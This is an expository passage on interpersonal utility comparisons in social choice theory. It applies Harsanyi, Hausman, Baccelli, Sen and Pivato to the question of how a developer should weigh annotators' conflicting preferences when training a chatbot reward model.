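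Harsanyi defended the assumption as ordinary scientific practice. He argued that if two people have similar preferences and react in similar ways, a hidden difference in their utilities is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". Rossi objects that assuming comparability doesn't help explain anyone's behavior. Adam's reactions depend on how strongly he prefers chowder to his other options, not on how that preference compares with Eve's. A theory that treats the children's utilities as comparable therefore predicts the same behavior as one that treats them as incomparable. Rossi also questions whether a theory's simplicity is evidence about how the world is.

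Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks economists have demanded too much of such comparisons. Paul Samuelson held that an assumption is meaningless unless it restricts the data we could observe. Pearce replies that this standard would also make it meaningless to ask whether the subject of an experiment has any feelings. Pearce treats comparisons as informed guesses. For example, suppose four of five kindergarten children prefer option *x* to option *y*, and the fifth prefers *y*. We then learn that the four would each get 1,001 toys under *x* and 1,000 under *y*, while the fifth has a fatal illness that only *y* would treat. No child's ranking has changed, but almost anyone choosing for the group would switch from *x* to *y*.

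Pearce's reply is persuasive against the claim that comparisons are meaningless. If we can infer from people's behavior that they have feelings, it is hard to see why we could never infer anything about how strong those feelings are. But such inferences are most reliable when people react alike or the stakes are very unequal. K chooses more consistently than M, so they don't react alike, and Harsanyi's principle applies to them only if we also assume that their choices are equally noisy.

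List offers another solution that doesn't need sensors. We stipulate that moving from one outcome, such as severe deprivation, to another, such as having plenty, is an equal gain for everyone. This works like scaling every annotator's utilities by the same two reference answers, but with outcomes instead of answers. List compares the stipulation to translation. W. V. Quine argued that observing speakers of an unknown language could never prove that their word "gavagai" means "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part". Translators manage anyway by relying on conventions that fit the evidence but don't follow from it.

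### Choosing whose position to occupy

Harsanyi also proposed a way for an impartial observer to compare people. The observer imagines being K, with K's tastes and circumstances, and then being M, with M's. We call the observer's preferences between these positions extended preferences, because they cover who one would be as well as what would happen.

Suppose the observer doesn't know who they will turn out to be, and has an equal chance of being any of *n* people. If the observer maximizes expected utility, they will rank each response *x* by

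(1/*n*)[*V*(*x*, 1) + *V*(*x*, 2) + … + *V*(*x*, *n*)],

where *V*(*x*, *i*) is the observer's utility for being person *i* when the model gives response *x*. When imagining being person *i*, the observer has to rank gambles exactly as person *i* does. It follows that

*V*(*x*, *i*) = *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*) + *b*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is positive. The observer therefore maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Unlike Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, this argument indicates where the weights come from, since *a*ᵢ is the value of one of person *i*'s units to the observer. The equal chances ensure that nobody counts for more because of who they are.

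But observers who fully respect K's and M's own preferences may still disagree about *a*ᵢ. K prefers *x* with a strength of 2.94, and M prefers *y* with a strength of 0.85. One observer may think M's unit is worth twice K's, which makes M's gain from *y* worth 1.70 of K's units, so *x* wins. Another may think it is worth four times K's, which makes M's gain worth 3.40, so *y* wins.

Rossi notes that the method works only if everyone has the same extended preferences, and that its defenders assume this of people who are alike in all relevant respects. They hope psychology can explain how people come to have different tastes, so that a sufficiently informed observer could take those causes into account. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that psychological laws would explain why Ira and Jill want different things, but would not show whose wants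 are better satisfied. If observers still disagree, combining their extended preferences is another social choice problem, and Arrow's conditions apply to it too.

Hausman's second objection would apply even if all observers agreed. You might prefer Jill's position to Ira's because her life is nobler, even though you think Ira is better off. If instead you prefer Ira's position because you think he is better off, your preference already depends on that comparison, so it can't justify it.

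These objections are strong if extended preferences are meant to define who is better off. They are weaker if extended preferences serve only as evidence, because people have some experience of different points of view. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) observes that we compare our present and past selves when we say that we enjoy the piano more than we did as teenagers. We also choose between possible future selves when we decide whether to get an education or undergo therapy. Pivato thinks it plausible that people who can make these comparisons can also make some comparisons with others, and he explores a model in which each person can accurately judge only people similar to themselves. On this view, someone who once depended on welfare benefits can better judge what a clear answer is worth to a claimant than someone who has only read about benefits.

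### Hausman's dilemma for preference satisfaction

Hausman argues that the trouble comes from equating welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. On this view, you are better off the more closely the world matches what you want, regardless of how you feel about it. Comparing Ira's welfare with Jill's then means comparing how high each person's situation ranks in their own preferences.

If we know only two people's rankings, we can identify the top and bottom of each, but we can't compare the positions in between. Counting the options above and below each position doesn't solve this, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options. If gambles count as options, there are infinitely many on either side. Cardinal utilities don't help if they have no upper or lower limit, because the distance to the top and the bottom is then infinite for everyone.

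Hausman thinks that if utilities are bounded, the only correct way to compare people is range normalization over everything a person has conceived of, not just the options in one decision. His reason is that a person at the bottom of their range has no satisfied preferences, so nobody can have less satisfaction than that. He doesn't defend the method as fair.

He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose Ira and Jill are both at the bottom, and someone claims that Jill is worse off. If Jill's preferences became identical to Ira's while she stayed at the bottom, the two would be equally badly off, so her welfare would have risen. But none of her preferences were satisfied before or after the change.

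The method implausibly counts people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, because what they have falls further short of the best they can conceive. Hausman concludes that we should reject the view that welfare is preference satisfaction, since moral theories need comparisons and this view yields the wrong ones. Weintraub, in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that Hausman fails to show that matching tops and bottoms is the only possible method. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to yield ethically acceptable comparisons may undermine other plausible theories too.

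A developer who accepts Hausman's method still can't apply it by rescaling scores on a few responses. Two answers to a tax question might be the best and worst available, but both would fall within a tiny part of each person's ranking of everything they can conceive of. The developer would need to know how large that part is for K and for M, and comparisons of chatbot answers don't show this.

### Comparing something other than welfare

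A developer may not need to compare people's welfare. Baccelli argues that avoiding Arrow's theorem always involves comparing people, either by their welfare or by what he calls "other personal data", such as the ranks they give to options.

His argument is easiest to follow with Borda scores. Suppose we calculate each annotator's scores but don't compare them with another annotator's. For any two responses, an annotator's scores then show only which one that annotator ranks higher. If we rank the responses using only that information, we satisfy Arrow's version of IIA, and the theorem implies that one annotator is a dictator. Borda counting avoids a dictator only because it compares the sizes of score differences across annotators. The same argument applies to other ways of converting each person's utilities into a special set of scores, including range normalization.

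Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond suggested that the need to compare "something" may not be very profound, since even choosing a dictator requires a comparison. Baccelli replies that the ban on dictators already rules out choosing people by name. He thinks the remaining claim is informative because it shows that adding comparable utilities and dropping IIA have more in common than most theorists recognize.

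Baccelli's result is compatible with a rule of equal treatment, although he doesn't ask whether ranks are a fair basis for decisions, and his framework leaves out information such as people's rights. A developer could count a step in K's ranking the same as a step in M's because each annotator deserves an equal say, without claiming that the steps bring equal benefits. No measurement of welfare could refute this rule, but critics could still call it unfair to whoever has more at stake. Its drawback is that paraphrases and other irrelevant responses can affect the outcome.

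People's claims could also be based on something other than their preferences. List notes that incomes and access to health care are fairly easy to compare, though they may not be what matters morally. A developer could score responses by how much time or money each person would lose. An hour is the same unit for everyone, and each response's score would depend only on its own consequences, so the ranking of two responses wouldn't depend on a third. However, the developer might then rank *x* above *y* even though everyone prefers *y*. And if several consequences matter, the developer needs an index that combines them. Pivato reports Arrow's objection that such an index raises problems as difficult as comparing utilities, because people with different goals would weigh its components differently.

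### Accepting only what a range of exchange rates supports

We can often compare one person's gains with another's losses without an exact exchange rate. Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Nearly everyone would say no, but nobody could state the correct weights. Sen's solution, as Pivato describes it, is to consider a range of weights and accept a ranking only if it holds under every set of weights in the range.

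Let *r* be the value of K's unit in terms of M's. The total favors *x* if 2.94*r* is greater than 0.85, which is true whenever *r* is above 0.29. We don't need to know whether K's unit is worth half of M's or twice as much, since *x* wins either way. The table applies two ranges of *r* to this disagreement and two others.

| K's preference for *x* | M's preference for *y* | *x* wins if *r* is above | Result if *r* is between 0.5 and 2 | Result if *r* is between 0.1 and 10 |
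|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0.85 | 0.29 | *x* | Undecided |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 0.2 | 3 | 15 | *y* | *y* |

If the range contains a single rate, we get the ordinary utilitarian ranking, and if it contains every positive rate, only unanimous preferences remain. Between these extremes, the method can leave some pairs of options unranked, which Arrow did not allow. It never produces a cycle, because if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* at every rate in the range, *x* also beats *z* at every rate.

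A comparison can be undecided even if the two responses aren't equally good. In the second row, suppose we improve *x* so that K prefers it to *y* by 1.1 and M's preference doesn't change. The result is still undecided when *r* is between 0.5 and 2, although the new *x* is better than the old one. If we treated both undecided results as ties, the old and new *x* would have to tie with each other.

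If we assign probabilities to the possible rates and average over them, as Pearce's talk of guesses suggests, the result can depend on whose unit we use. In the second row, suppose K's unit is equally likely to be worth four of M's or a quarter of one. In M's units, K's gain averages 2.125 (the mean of 4 and 0.25) and M's is 1, so *x* wins. In K's units, M's gain averages 2.125 and K's is 1, so *y* wins. To average consistently, we would need a third unit whose value we held fixed, such as the gap between List's two reference outcomes. The range method avoids this problem because it gives the same result in either person's units.

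The developer still has to state the range carefully. Suppose each annotator's unit is between half and double some standard. K's unit could then be worth anything from a quarter of M's to four times M's, and because a quarter is less than 0.29, *x* no longer wins. In a large group, such a range can be too cautious, because most of the errors will cancel in the total if they are unrelated to which side people take. They won't cancel if, for example, most of the people who prefer *y* label at the end of a long shift, when they choose less consistently.

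Pivato's own model ranks combinations of a person's mind and circumstances instead of using exchange rates, and it leaves many pairs unranked. Someone who is safe, healthy and comfortable is better off than someone dying of hemorrhagic fever, but two people in similar circumstances may be impossible to rank. In its basic form, the model shows who is better off but not how large anyone's gain is, so it suits maximin better than a utilitarian sum. Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief. Most choices between chatbot answers are less clear-cut, but some set a lethal dose against a matter of style.

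### What a developer could know about annotators

A developer can collect evidence for any of these approaches, but each one also requires a decision that the evidence doesn't settle.

| Approach | Evidence a developer could collect | What the developer must state as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior or physiology | How consistently, quickly or visibly each annotator reacts | The same reaction means the same gain for everyone |
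| Reference outcomes | Choices between an answer and gambles on the two outcomes | The two outcomes are equally far apart for everyone |
| Impartial observer | Judgments from people who have been in both positions | Whose judgments count when they disagree |
| Hausman's method | Each person's ranking of everything they have conceived of | Welfare is preference satisfaction |
| Claims | Time, money or health that each person would lose | Which losses count, and how much |
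| Equal treatment | Each annotator's ranking | A step in rank counts the same for everyone |

Suppose K is an editor who prefers *x* because it reads better, and M is a benefits claimant who prefers *y* because it states the deadline for an appeal. With no other information, the developer might treat their units of strength as equal, and *x* would win. The developer tests both annotators on questions with known answers and finds K four times as consistent. If the same is true of their preferences, one of K's units of strength is worth a quarter of M's, just below the 0.29 that *x* needs to win. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, *r* is between 0.125 and 0.5, a range that includes 0.29, so the result is undecided.

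The developer could also find out what happens to people who miss the deadline. If they lose a month's income, that is a good reason to choose *y*, much as the illness was in Pearce's example. This evidence concerns the people who will use the answer, so the developer can collect it even if the annotators have nothing at stake. But the claim that a month's income matters more than good prose is still a value judgment, even if hardly anyone would dispute it.

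When the range leaves a pair of answers undecided, the developer could show users both or let them choose a setting. A single reward model gives every answer a score, so it will rank the undecided pairs too. A developer who trains one needs to choose a rule for those pairs and disclose it.
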